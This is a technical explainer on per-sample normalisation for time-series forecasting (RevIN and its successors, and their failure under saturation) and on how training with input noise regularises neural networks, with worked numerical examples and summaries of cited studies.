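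In return, patterns transfer between series of different sizes. Suppose a network has learned that −1, 0, 1 is followed by 2. Converting that 2 back to each window's original scale gives forecasts of 8, 108 and 80 for the three windows in the table. A network trained on households can apply the same pattern to a factory without having received numbers of that size.

A similar invariance can help with images. Tang (2021) observes in *CrossNorm and SelfNorm for Generalization Under Distribution Shifts* that swapping the mean and variance of the colour channels between two pictures transfers the style of one to the other. Style usually matters less than shape for recognising objects in CIFAR images. Tang uses the swap to make extra training images, which encourages a network to rely less on style, whereas per-sample normalisation removes the mean and variance. Neither method is suitable for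 measurements whose units or zero point are meaningful.

### Reversible instance normalisation step by step

Reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, is the best-known per-sample method in forecasting. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, proposed it for non-stationary series, meaning series whose mean, variance or other statistical properties change over time. For the window 20, 40, 60 the steps are:

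1. Compute the window's mean, 40, and standard deviation, 20, and standardise it to −1, 0, 1.
2. Multiply by α and add β. These are learned numbers that all windows share. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the input becomes −1, 0.5, 2.
3. Pass the result through the network, which outputs, say, 3.5.
4. Undo the second step: (3.5 − 0.5)/1.5 = 2.
5. Undo the first step: 2 × 20 + 40 = 80.

The second step uses the same α and β for all windows, so every window then has mean β and standard deviation α, and the window's own level is not restored.

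The final forecast does depend on the original level, but only in one fixed way. Write F(x) for the whole procedure. If a window changes from x to ax + b, its mean m becomes am + b, its standard deviation s becomes as, and the network's output stays the same. Therefore

F(ax + b) = a · F(x) + b

Adding 40 to every reading raises the forecast by exactly 40, and doubling every reading doubles the forecast. Both properties are built into the procedure, so training cannot change them.

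The training loss can be computed in normalised units or, after the scale has been restored, in the original units. In the original units, a window's squared error is s² times its squared error in normalised units, so a window with s = 20 counts 100 times as much as a window with s = 2 and the same relative error. In normalised units, both windows count equally.

### When per-sample scaling lowers the error

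Berthelier and colleagues tested each part of RevIN separately. They distinguish temporal shift, where a forecaster's inputs change after the training period, from spatial shift, where inputs from new customers or sensors differ from those in the training data. Their main test had both, because it used unseen users on unseen dates.

They used PatchTST, a transformer for time series, with the same architecture and training settings throughout. Each result is an average over five random seeds, except in the two longest Traffic settings, where they could run only one. The table below gives the mean squared error for forecasting 24 hours from the previous 168. Errors are comparable only within a row.

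| Dataset | No normalisation | Dataset-level | RevIN | RevIN, loss in normalised units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

On Electricity, RevIN's error was about a twenty-fifth of the error with dataset-level normalisation. Much of this advantage seems to come from handling new customers. On new dates for customers in the training data, the error was 20.56 with dataset-level normalisation and 8.52 with RevIN, a factor of only 2.4. On Traffic, RevIN raised the error by 12% in this setting and by 18% when forecasting 504 hours from 504.

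Across all fifteen settings, some with synthetic data, RevIN cut the error by an average of 71% compared with no normalisation. The same table lists an average cut of 7% for dataset-level normalisation, but the cuts in its individual rows average about 51%, so the true gap between the methods is narrower than the listed averages suggest.

DLinear, a simple model that forecasts with weighted sums of past values, showed the same pattern as PatchTST. Compared with dataset-level normalisation, RevIN lowered its error on Electricity and raised it on Traffic.

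Computing the loss in normalised units reduced the error on Electricity by more than a third, even though the test measured error in the original units. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that weighting small and large customers equally helps the network generalise. The change made almost no difference on Solar and Traffic.

The learned numbers α and β did not help. In the main test, on new users and new dates, removing them never changed PatchTST's error by more than 0.01. Berthelier and colleagues explain why α and β cannot learn a regular change between the look-back window and the future, though they might seem suited to it. Suppose the future mean is always above the past mean by δ times the window's standard deviation. The output of step 4 must already include this rise of δ. Because step 4 exactly reverses step 2, the network has to learn the rise, whatever the values of α and β.

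They tried adding a separate learned adjustment at the output only, with different values for different groups of users. On synthetic data with a fixed δ for each group, this cut the error by 15% when the adjustment started at the right values, but by only 0.3% when it did not. It failed on real datasets, where δ varied over time even for a single user.

The Traffic result is harder to explain. Berthelier and colleagues point out that the dataset has little temporal or spatial shift, and that RevIN increases the energy distance between the training and test periods, a measure of how much they differ, from 0.32 to 0.92. But dataset-level normalisation increases it further, to 1.39, and gives lower forecasting errors. Dataset-level normalisation also multiplies the distance between old and new sensors by the same factor, about 4.3, as a change of units would. Comparing distances before and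 after scaling is therefore of little use. It seems more likely that the absolute level of a road sensor's readings helps to predict the next day's traffic, perhaps because it indicates how close the road is to capacity, though the ablation does not test this.

### Two identical windows below a ceiling

An upper limit on a series is enough to make RevIN fail, as Berthelier and colleagues illustrate with a signal that saturates.

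Suppose a solar plant has a maximum output of 100 units. In one window the output is 40, 50, 60, and the next value is 70. In another it is 80, 90, 100, and the next value is still 100 because the plant cannot produce more. Subtracting each window's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is 10 in both cases, turns both windows into −1, 0, 1, so a network that sees only the normalised values cannot tell them apart.

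If the network's output is u, the forecasts after step 5 are 50 + 10u and 90 + 10u. The first is correct if u = 2 and the second if u = 1, but the network receives the same input both times and can give only one answer. If the two cases are equally common, the squared error is smallest at u = 1.5. The forecasts are then 65 and 105, so each is wrong by 5 and the second exceeds the plant's maximum. More training data or a larger network would not help.

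Restoring the level at the output does not solve this. It correctly places one forecast relative to 50 and the other relative to 90, but the network calculates each forecast's distance from the window's mean without any information about the level. The right distance is 20 in the first case and 10 in the second. By the formula above, the second window is 40 higher than the first, so RevIN must forecast a value 40 higher, although the correct difference is 30.

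With dataset-level normalisation, the two windows would remain different inputs, and a network could learn both answers. But it would need enough examples at each level, and it might still do badly on a plant ten times the size.

In practice, the damage depends on how much the window's shape reveals about its level. A longer window might include yesterday's output, with a flat top where the plant reached its maximum. Normalisation preserves the flat top, so a network could use it to infer that maximum. If the operator knows the maximum, another solution is to cap the forecasts at 100 both in training and in use. The network can then output u = 2 for both windows, and the cap reduces the second forecast from 110 to 100. Neither solution works if the window is short and the maximum is unknown.

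Berthelier and colleagues describe the general problem as a conditional shift, in which the same normalised past leads to different futures in different contexts. RevIN assumes that the normalised future depends only on the normalised past. Saturation can break that assumption, and so can a change in behaviour between two periods or two groups of customers.

### Returning the mean and standard deviation

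The most direct remedy is to give the network m and s as two extra inputs. Together with the normalised window, they contain all the information in the original window. In the solar example, the network would also receive the mean and could learn to output 2 when it is 50 and 1 when it is 90.

This also brings back the problem that per-sample normalisation was meant to solve. The extra inputs need dataset-level scaling, and for a plant with a mean output of 900 they would lie far outside the range of the training data. If the plant's capacity is known, the window's mean divided by capacity is a better extra input, because 0.5 means half of capacity at a plant of any size.

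*Non-stationary Transformers* (2022) instead returns the statistics inside the network, in the attention layers, to restore useful differences between windows. The paper's term for the loss of these differences is "over-stationarization". A transformer's attention layers set how much each position in a sequence draws on every other position. They compute a score for each pair of positions, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that depend only on the differences between scores.

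A simple case shows what normalisation removes from attention. Let the score for positions i and j be the product of their two values. In terms of the normalised values, it is

xᵢxⱼ = s² · x′ᵢx′ⱼ + m · s · x′ⱼ + (terms that do not involve j)

For a given position i, the terms without j add the same amount to every score, so softmax cancels them. Compared with attention on the normalised window, attention on the raw window has an extra factor of s² and an extra shift that depends on the mean. *Non-stationary Transformers* therefore replaces each normalised score by

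τ · score + Δⱼ

Small networks calculate τ from the window's standard deviation and Δ from its mean, and both also take the raw window as input. They have to learn τ and Δ because the exact formula holds only if the earlier processing is linear. In the solar example, Δ can differ between the two windows, so the main network can produce different outputs for them. The method does not use RevIN's α and β.

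*Non-stationary Transformers* reports a headline 49.43% reduction in mean squared error for a standard transformer. That figure combines the effects of per-sample normalisation and returning the statistics. Normalisation alone can produce very large gains, as on Electricity, so the figure is poor evidence that returning the statistics helps.

Several later forecasting papers start from the same problem. *Exploring Over-stationarization in Deep Learning-based Bus/Tram Arrival Time Prediction* (2025) notes that denormalisation has no learnable parameters and uses only summary statistics, so it cannot supply what the network failed to capture from the normalised sequence. *Considering Nonstationary within Multivariate Time Series with Variational Hierarchical Transformer for Forecasting* (2024) adds that training on windows with identical means and variances makes uneventful forecasts more likely.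 *TTCD* (2026) addresses the problem outside forecasting, in a method for finding which variables in a system influence which others. It uses a separate network to learn correction factors for attention, on the grounds that attention alone cannot make up for what normalisation weakens.

All of these designs are specific to one kind of network. Berthelier and colleagues agree that a robust forecaster probably needs some access to the original statistics, but they consider it an open question how to provide it in a way that works for any architecture.

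Time stamps are another source of context. *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2024) combined a linear forecast from past values with a second forecast from time stamps such as the hour, weekday and season. This reduced the linear model's mean squared error on Electricity and Traffic by 23% on average. The 96-hour look-back window was too short to contain a full week, so the weekday added missing information. Identical windows from a Friday and a Sunday can then have different forecasts. But the method applies the window's mean and standard deviation to the combined forecast, so windows with the same shape, hour and date still get the same relative forecast, whatever their level. Time stamps would help in the solar example only if the plant tended to reach its ceiling at particular times.

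### Learning the statistics

RevIN also assumes that the window's mean and standard deviation suit the forecast period. Some of its successors try to learn better statistics. Berthelier and colleagues describe Dish-TS, which learns to calculate two pairs of scaling factors from the window, one for the input and one for the output. SAN divides the window into slices, normalises each slice separately, and predicts the statistics of future slices from those of past ones. For a series that is levelling off, SAN could therefore predict a future mean close to the ceiling, which RevIN cannot do.

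The extra freedom can make training unstable. *NoRIN* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) compared several schemes across six networks, five datasets and three forecast lengths, with three random seeds for each combination. With Informer, a transformer-based forecaster, on exchange rates 96 steps ahead, Dish-TS had an average error of 3.09 and a standard deviation between seeds of 3.04, while RevIN's average error was 0.21. With the linear model DLinear, Dish-TS was stable on the same task, with an error of 0.15 against 0.12 for RevIN. SAN performed about as well as RevIN in most of the comparisons. Zhang and Xiao caution that the instability occurred under their particular training budget, and Berthelier and colleagues note that Dish-TS needs careful regularisation.

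### Outliers and rules for choosing a method

A single spike can distort a window's mean and standard deviation. The values 10, 11, 12, 13 have a mean of 11.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Adding a reading of 100 raises these to 29.2 and 39.6. After normalisation, the four ordinary values all fall between −0.48 and −0.41, so the differences between them almost vanish.

For a linear forecaster with weights wᵢ and a constant c, it is possible to calculate how the distorted statistics affect the result. The forecast after denormalisation is

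ŷ = Σ wᵢxᵢ + (1 − Σ wᵢ) · m + c · s

Even if the model gives almost no weight to the time step with the spike, the spike still influences the forecast through m and s.

Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, tested a version of RevIN with more robust statistics. It replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. For the five values above, the median is 12 and the MAD is 1, so the spike has little effect on either.

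The experiments used DLinear with a look-back window of 336 steps. For forecasts 96 steps ahead on the Electricity dataset, the mean squared error was 13.3 with no per-sample normalisation, 104.0 with RevIN and 12.9 with the robust version. The mean absolute error only nearly doubled under RevIN, from 0.40 to 0.78, so a few very large errors must account for most of the increase in squared error.

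This appears to contradict the ablation by Berthelier and colleagues, in which RevIN did extremely well on Electricity. One likely reason is that they removed windows of constant values, which cause problems because their standard deviation is zero, and several users with too many missing values. The two studies also split the data differently. A ranking of normalisation methods on Electricity may therefore depend on how the researchers handled gaps in the records.

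Robust statistics are a disadvantage if a spike is a real signal. The spike might mark the start of a more volatile period, and RevIN's larger standard deviation would then suit the future values better. In Fu and Yang's results, RevIN did slightly better than the robust version on most forecast lengths for ETTh2, a dataset from electricity transformers. When forecasting exchange rates 720 steps ahead, both versions had more than twice the error of the model without per-sample normalisation.

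No method was best everywhere, so Fu and Yang tested a rule for choosing one based on how often a dataset had a sudden change near the end of a window. They used RevIN for datasets with frequent changes, expecting sensitive statistics to adapt faster, and a variant of the robust method for the rest. Under this rule, they used RevIN for Electricity, where it failed. The adaptive scheme had the worst average rank of the five options, 4.17, while the simple robust version had the best, 2.08.

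Fu and Yang then reversed the rule on a sample of the Electricity data. The error fell to 47.5, compared with 56.7 for RevIN and 53.9 for the simple robust version. They conclude that adaptive selection can work if the rule is right. The evidence is thin, because they fixed the choice by hand for one dataset after learning that the original choice had failed, so the experiment compared normalisation methods without testing a rule for choosing between them. The Electricity errors also vary a great deal between runs. The original adaptive scheme applies RevIN to this data, yet its errors 96 steps ahead were 128 and 195 in two sets of results, against 104 for RevIN itself. Fu and Yang acknowledge that results from a linear model may not carry over to more complex networks.

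### Nonlinear normalisation

Standardisation, robust or not, only shifts and stretches a window. A spike remains just as extreme relative to the other values. Zhang and Xiao replace this linear step with a curve that compresses large values:

z = ε + δ · arcsinh((x − median)/MAD)

Here δ controls how strongly the curve compresses extreme values, and ε corrects for asymmetry. The function arcsinh is almost a straight line near zero but grows logarithmically further out. With δ = 1 and ε = 0, the window 10, 11, 12, 13, 100 becomes −1.4, −0.9, 0, 0.9, 5.2. Without arcsinh, the last value would be 88. The inverse function, sinh, restores the original units after the network makes its forecast.

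Training δ and ε along with the network's weights did not work. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), δ and ε drifted towards values that made the curve almost a straight line, and the method turned back into RevIN. Zhang and Xiao argue that a flexible network can compensate for any such curve by adjusting its weights, so the loss provides little guidance on the curve's shape. They therefore chose δ and ε by a separate search on validation data and kept them fixed during training.

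The resulting method, NoRIN, had a lower error than RevIN in 83 of 90 combinations of network, dataset and forecast length. The mean squared error fell by 0.056 on average, but about a quarter of that improvement came from one combination, in which RevIN's error was 2.27, with a standard deviation of 1.93 between seeds, and NoRIN's was 1.00. With PatchTST on the ETTm1 electricity data, 96 steps ahead, the error fell only from 0.2985 to 0.2967. NoRIN also benefited from a search with dozens of trials for every combination. The five datasets did not include Electricity, where outliers harmed RevIN's forecasts most in Fu and Yang's tests.

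NoRIN does not restore the lost level either, because (x − median)/MAD is the same for x and ax + b. The solar plant's two windows, (40, 50, 60) and (80, 90, 100), still become identical inputs.

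## How does noise during training change the function a network learns?

A network trained with fresh noise cannot fit every noisy version of an example exactly, so training favours the function with the lowest average loss over those versions. This is usually equivalent to ordinary training with a preference for smooth functions, and the strength of that preference depends on the scale of the inputs.

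### A linear model

Take a model that predicts wx from a single input x, and let t be the correct answer. Noise ξ with mean 0 and standard deviation σ changes the prediction to wx + wξ, and the squared error becomes

(wx − t)² + 2wξ(wx − t) + w²ξ²

On average over the noise, the middle term is zero and ξ² equals σ². With half the squared error as the loss, training with noise therefore minimises

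½ · average of (wx − t)² + ½σ²w²

The second part is a penalty on the squared weight. Least squares with this penalty is called ridge regression, so for a linear model the two methods are equivalent. The equivalence is exact at any noise level, and the noise does not have to be Gaussian. It requires averaging over fresh noise, which a fixed set of ten noisy copies only approximates. *Heuristics for Improving Generalization* (Reed and Marks, 1999) cites earlier work that derived the penalty for single-layer linear networks.

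Suppose the true weight is 1 and x has mean zero and standard deviation s. The loss is then ½s²(w − 1)² + ½σ²w², apart from a constant, and its minimum is at

w = s² / (s² + σ²)

With σ = 0.5, in the same units as x, the learned weight depends heavily on s:

| Standard deviation of the input | Learned weight (true weight 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.99998 |

The same noise nearly eliminates the first input and has no practical effect on the last. The columns of a raw table that the model ignores would therefore depend on the choice of units, as they do with a weight penalty on unscaled inputs. After standardisation, σ = 0.5 is half of every column's standard deviation.

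When inputs are correlated, noise still shrinks the weights on some combinations of them more than others, even after standardisation. For the four patients, the variance is 1.73 along the difference between standardised age and platelet count, and 0.27 along their sum. Noise with σ = 0.5 multiplies the weight on the difference by 0.87 and the weight on the sum by 0.52. The stronger shrinkage along the sum is useful if that low-variance direction holds mostly measurement error. Whitening the data first would make both factors 0.8.

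A shrunken weight increases error on clean inputs but reduces it on inputs with the same noise as in training. For s = 1, the weight 0.8 gives an average squared error of 0.04 on clean inputs, where the true weight gives none. On the noisy inputs, the weight 0.8 gives an error of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the true weight.

### Bishop's derivation

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extended this result to nonlinear networks. Tikhonov regularisation penalises a function's derivatives, so that training prefers smooth solutions. The derivation for one input and one output has three steps.

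1. Expand the output around the clean input: y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″, where y′ is the slope and y″ the curvature at x.
2. Put this into the loss and keep terms up to ξ². With r = y − t for the error on the clean input, the result is ½r² + ξry′ + ½ξ²[(y′)² + ry″].
3. Average over the noise. The term with ξ disappears and ξ² becomes σ².

If E is the loss without noise, the loss with noise is approximately

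E + ½σ² · average of [(y′)² + r · y″]

For y = x² and a target of 0, direct calculation gives a σ² term of 3σ²x², which matches the formula's ½σ²(4x² + 2x²) and confirms its coefficients. One circulating copy of Bishop's paper has an extra factor of ½ on the curvature term, which would give 2.5σ²x². This looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect his conclusion because he later drops that term. With several inputs and outputs, the formula sums the contributions of every input and output, provided that the noise on different inputs is uncorrelated.

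The first part of the penalty, (y′)², discourages steep slopes at the training inputs. The second part, r · y″, is negative wherever the error and the curvature have opposite signs, and it has no lower bound. An algorithm that minimised the formula directly could therefore keep lowering it by bending the function ever more sharply. This problem comes only from truncating the expansion, since the real loss with noise can't fall below zero.

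Bishop argues that the second part vanishes at the optimum. Suppose the same input occurs many times in the data, half the time with target 3 and half with target 5. The best output is 4. The errors are then 1 and −1, and r · y″ averages to zero although neither error is small. Adding noise moves the best output by an amount proportional to σ², so the average error is also of that order. Since the term already has σ² in front of it, what remains is proportional to σ⁴, which is negligible for small σ. This leaves

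E + ½σ² · average of (y′)²

The argument holds only if the noise is small, there is enough data for the errors to average out at each input, and the network is flexible enough to reach the average target. As alternatives to adding noise under these conditions, Bishop proposes minimising the penalised loss directly, or training normally and then calculating a correction to the weights.

He derives a similar result for classification with the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability y that the network gives to a class. The penalty becomes (y′)² / (y(1 − y)). The network usually computes a score a and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, y = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which makes the penalty y(1 − y)(a′)². The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where y = 0.5, and about 0.01 where y = 0.99, so noise penalises a given slope in the score about 25 times as heavily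 at the boundary.

### An's objection

An's 1996 paper, *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, concludes that the penalties from input noise are related to those of regularisation but distinct from them. According to Yuan and colleagues, An's objection is that noise also adds a term, unnoticed in earlier studies, that depends on the fitting errors. This is a little unfair to Bishop, since his derivation contains such a term and the disagreement is over whether he was justified in dropping it.

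Training with input noise and training with a slope penalty can give different functions, as a parabola shows. Let the target be t = x², with inputs spread evenly over a long range. If the network receives a noisy input z = x + ξ, the target is (z − ξ)², which averages z² + σ², so this is the best function to learn under noise. Minimising E plus the slope penalty instead requires y − σ²y″ = x², and the solution is y = x² + 2σ². Both methods raise the curve, but the slope penalty raises it twice as far, however small the noise is.

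Bishop's reasoning fails here because the dropped term is close to zero at the optimum, but its rate of change as the function varies is not, and that rate affects where the minimum lies. Keeping the term gives the correct answer, z² + σ². Linear models avoid the problem because their curvature is zero. For a nonlinear network, "equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation" is a good description of the kind of effect noise has, but the predicted size of the effect can be wrong by a factor of two.

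In An's simulations on one regression problem and one classification problem, input noise improved generalisation on both, while weight noise improved it only on the classification problem.

### Large noise blurs the target

The expansion uses only the slope and curvature at the clean input, so it becomes inaccurate when the noise is large enough to move inputs across bends and steps in the function. Another description works at any noise level. Reed and Marks point out that a noisy input could have come from several clean inputs with different targets, but the network can give only one output for it. Under squared error, the best output is the average of those targets, weighted by how likely each clean input is to be the source.

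If the training inputs cover the whole space evenly, this average is the convolution of the target with the noise distribution, which is a weighted moving average of the target. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) gives the example of a step, which Gaussian noise turns into a smooth S-shaped curve. Suppose the correct output is 0 below age 60 and 1 above it. If the noise has σ = 0.5 on standardised ages, or 7.5 years, the best output under noise is 0.5 at age 60, 0.84 at 67.5 and 0.98 at 75. More training or a larger network would not restore the sharp step.

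In *Noise Injection*, Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) explain that averaging a function over Gaussian noise changes it in the same way that heat flow evens out temperatures along a metal bar, with σ² in the role of time. Sharp features disappear before broad ones. The expansion in Bishop's derivation is like measuring the initial rate of change and assuming it stays constant. Grandvalet and colleagues accordingly find that the quality of such approximations depends on how smooth the network is overall, not just near the training inputs.

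Blurring and a slope penalty have different effects on a target such as the wave sin(kx), where a larger k means a faster wave. With evenly spread inputs, blurring by Gaussian noise multiplies the wave's height by e^(−k²σ²/2), while the slope penalty multiplies it by 1/(1 + k²σ²).

| kσ | Height left after training with noise | Height left with the slope penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
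| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The slope penalty removes about twice as much of a slow wave as the noise does, as it did with the parabola, but much less of a fast wave. Replacing noise with the penalty would therefore keep more of the fine detail and lose more of the broad shape.

Real training sets are finite, with gaps between the inputs. In that case the best function under Gaussian noise is a form of the kernel regression that Koistinen and Holmström connected with noise training:

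y(z) = Σ t_q K(z − x_q) / Σ K(z − x_q), where K(u) = e^(−u²/2σ²)

Here x_q and t_q are the training inputs and their targets. Suppose there are only two examples, with target 0 at x = 0 and target 1 at x = 1. With σ = 0.5, the function rises gently between them, with a slope of 1 at the midpoint. With σ = 0.1, it is almost flat around each example and rises sharply between them, with a slope of 25 at the midpoint. Small noise therefore flattens the function near the data but does not guarantee that it is smooth everywhere, because it still has to rise from 0 to 1 somewhere between the two examples.

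A trained network may not reach this ideal solution, because its architecture and the length of training also affect how it fills the gaps between training points. Noise still constrains what it learns, though. Reed and Marks argue that a large network trained on isolated points can form an arbitrarily complicated surface through them. Noise extends the target over the whole input space, so the network has to use its spare capacity to approximate the smoothed target.

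For one kind of network, Reed and colleagues found a way to calculate the average effect of noise without adding any. The network has one hidden layer, a linear output, and hidden units with the shape of the cumulative normal distribution, which closely resembles the usual logistic curve. Averaging the network's output over Gaussian input noise is then the same as replacing each hidden unit's weight vector w by

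w / √(1 + σ²‖w‖²)

and dividing its threshold by the same factor. With σ = 0.1, a weight vector of length 1 shrinks to 0.995, while one of length 100 shrinks to 9.95. However large the weights, the length after scaling stays below 1/σ. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all weights by the same proportion, but this formula has almost no effect on small ones.

Reed and colleagues checked the formula on a network with two inputs and three hidden units. Averaging over 2,000 noisy samples at each point of a 64 × 64 grid took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time. Evaluating the formula took a few seconds, and the two results differed by 0.0145 (root mean square). The formula is exact only for this architecture, and it describes how noise affects a given network's average output, not which weights training with noise would find.

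### Noise in every layer

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, analysed networks with Gaussian noise on the inputs and also on the activations of each hidden layer. For squared error, the main part of the resulting penalty is

R = ½ · average of Σ σ_k² ‖J_k‖²

The sum runs over the layers, σ_k is the noise level at layer k, and ‖J_k‖² is the sum of the squared slopes of the outputs with respect to that layer's activations. Layer 0 is the input, so its term is Bishop's slope penalty.

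R leaves out the terms with errors and higher derivatives, so Camuto and colleagues measured the size of this remainder. In networks with 256 units per layer, R was larger than the remainder before training, at noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and during the first 100 training steps. This comparison covers only the start of training, when wide networks are well approximated by linear ones. Camuto and colleagues also trained networks on R without noise. The test loss of these networks stayed close to that of noise-trained networks throughout training, which is better evidence that R captures most of the effect.

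They then expressed the penalty in terms of frequencies. A Fourier transform writes a function as a sum of waves. The slope of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so a wave's average squared slope grows with the square of its frequency ω. A wave of height 0.1 and frequency 50 therefore adds the same penalty as a wave of height 1 and frequency 5. The exact formula is more complicated, because the penalty counts slopes only where there are data and the data points are not spread evenly, but it still penalises high frequencies more.

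To test this, Camuto and colleagues trained six-layer ReLU networks to fit a sum of ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles per unit of input. Networks trained with noise of variance 0.1 added to every layer except the last learned functions with weaker high frequencies than networks trained without noise, and so did networks trained on R. All ten waves were part of the target, so a network that misses the fast ones has lost signal, although Camuto and colleagues describe the result as avoiding overfitting. The noise was also large for this task, since its standard deviation of 0.32 is longer than a full cycle of the slowest wave, which is 0.2. If the input was on the scale of the formula, the blurring calculation above implies that noise on the input alone should have removed almost all of the target.

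Camuto and colleagues also predict that noise in every layer smooths the later layers most. Noise added at any layer passes through all the layers after it, so a late layer's slopes contribute to more terms of R than an early layer's. The weights in their noise-trained networks did become smaller from layer to layer, a pattern absent from networks trained without noise.

Scale may partly explain why noise on hidden activations and noise on inputs have different effects. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes the activations between them ten times as large. Noise of a fixed size on those activations then affects the output much less. A network can therefore reduce the penalty from hidden noise by making early weights large and later ones small, without becoming any smoother. This doesn't work for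 input noise, because preprocessing fixes the scale of the inputs.

Smaller slopes should also make a classifier harder to disturb. The margin of an input is the distance to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Camuto and colleagues use an approximate lower bound for correctly classified inputs:

margin ≥ (score of the true class − next highest score) / (√2 ‖J₀‖)

If the gap between the scores is 3 and ‖J₀‖ is 2, the margin is at least about 1.06. Halving ‖J₀‖ doubles this bound only if the gap stays the same. A network that halved all its scores would halve both the gap and ‖J₀‖, and its margin would not change. Camuto and colleagues found that ‖J₀‖ was smaller with noise in every layer than with noise on the inputs alone, but this does not prove that the margins were larger.

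In a more direct test of sensitivity, they added increasing amounts of noise to test images from CIFAR10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy fell most slowly for the networks trained with noise in every layer and for those trained on R.

Noise also improved calibration, which measures how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated classifier makes predictions with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct. The noise-trained networks had a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy, and they made fewer predictions with near-total certainty. A penalty on steep scores should have both effects. Camuto and colleagues note that random guessing on a balanced test set would have a gap of almost zero, so good calibration alone does not make a classifier useful.

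### Multiplicative noise

If the noise is proportional to the input, x′ = x(1 + κZ) with Z a standard normal random number, the penalty no longer depends on units. Its strength κ is a pure number, and the noise on an input x has standard deviation κ|x|. For the linear model with true weight 1 and an input with mean zero, the penalty is ½κ²s²w², so the learned weight is

w = 1 / (1 + κ²)

With κ = 0.5, this is 0.8 whether s is 1 or 100. Additive noise gave 0.8 for s = 1 and 0.99998 for s = 100.

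The effect of multiplicative noise still depends on the input's mean. If the input has mean m and the model includes a constant, the learned weight is s² / (s² + κ²(s² + m²)). For body temperature with a mean of 37 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.7, even κ = 0.1 adds noise of about 3.7 degrees, and the learned weight is only 0.03. If the mean is subtracted first, the weight is 0.99.

Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, worked out how multiplicative noise affects a nonlinear network. They call the noise "masking", although the multipliers are normally distributed around 1 rather than limited to 0 and 1. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and only the weights into that layer change during training.

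The ReLU's sharp corner makes an expansion in derivatives awkward, so they average over the noise directly. A unit's sum z = w · x becomes a normal random variable with mean z and standard deviation v = κ‖w ⊙ x‖, where w ⊙ x multiplies each weight by its own input. The unit's average output is

z · Φ(z/v) + v · φ(z/v)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. Far from zero, this is almost the same as the ordinary ReLU. Near zero, it replaces the corner with a curve. At z = 0 and v = 0.2, for example, the average output is 0.08, while the ReLU gives 0.

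The expected loss then splits into three parts. The first is the loss of a network with smoothed units, for which Kolomyaki and colleagues use only the first term of the formula above. The second is a penalty like the one in ridge regression, except that it multiplies each weight by the corresponding input before squaring, so weights on large inputs are penalised more. The third is an approximation error, which shrinks at least in proportion to κ.

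They also prove that training with this noise reduces the loss on clean data exponentially, but only to a floor that rises with κ. The theorem requires small noise and an extremely wide network, whose width grows with the fourth power of the number of training examples. Their simulation used 500 examples, for which that power is about 60 billion, but the network had only 100 hidden units, so the proof does not cover it. The loss still fell and then levelled off, at a higher value for each increase in κ, as the theory predicts.

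On CIFAR-10, Kolomyaki and colleagues measured accuracy on clean test images after training with different values of κ. For a dense network with 4,096 hidden units, κ of about 0.2 improved accuracy, even though training already included dropout and random crops and flips. At higher values, accuracy fell steadily, to 49.88% at κ = 1.8. The noise did not improve a convolutional network's accuracy, which stayed at about 71% at κ = 0.2 and declined at higher values, possibly because the network already had several other forms of regularisation, including batch normalisation and three dropout layers, and its architecture also restricts the functions it can learn.

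Strong noise also made membership inference attacks less successful. These attacks try to work out from a network's outputs whether a particular example was in its training set. Kolomyaki and colleagues score the attack on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. After 120 passes through the training data, the score was 0.78 for a network trained without noise, 0.69 with κ = 0.5 and 0.54 with κ = 1.8. The noise-trained networks evidently responded less distinctively to the examples they had trained on, but κ = 1.8, which protected those examples best, also left the dense network below 50% accuracy.

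## Which disturbances does training with noise protect against?

Training with noise makes a network better at handling the same kind of noise. For several years researchers disagreed about whether it also helps with other corruptions, such as blur, snow or fog. Later experiments suggest that part of the benefit carries over to many corruptions, especially those that affect fine detail, but that training with noise helps little or not at all with fog or reduced contrast.

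### Networks that coped with only one distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that training on one type of image distortion gave very little protection against others. They trained a separate 50-layer network from scratch on each type, using photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, sorted into 16 everyday categories. The networks consistently beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on the first performed at chance (6.25%) on the second.

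The networks may have learned tricks that suit only one type of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels pure black or white and leaves the rest intact, so a network can ignore the pure black and white pixels and use the others, whereas uniform noise changes every pixel. The distortions were also severe. During training, salt-and-pepper noise replaced between 0 and 95% of the pixels, with an average of 44%. Uniform noise was added to images that had already been converted to greyscale and reduced to 30% contrast.

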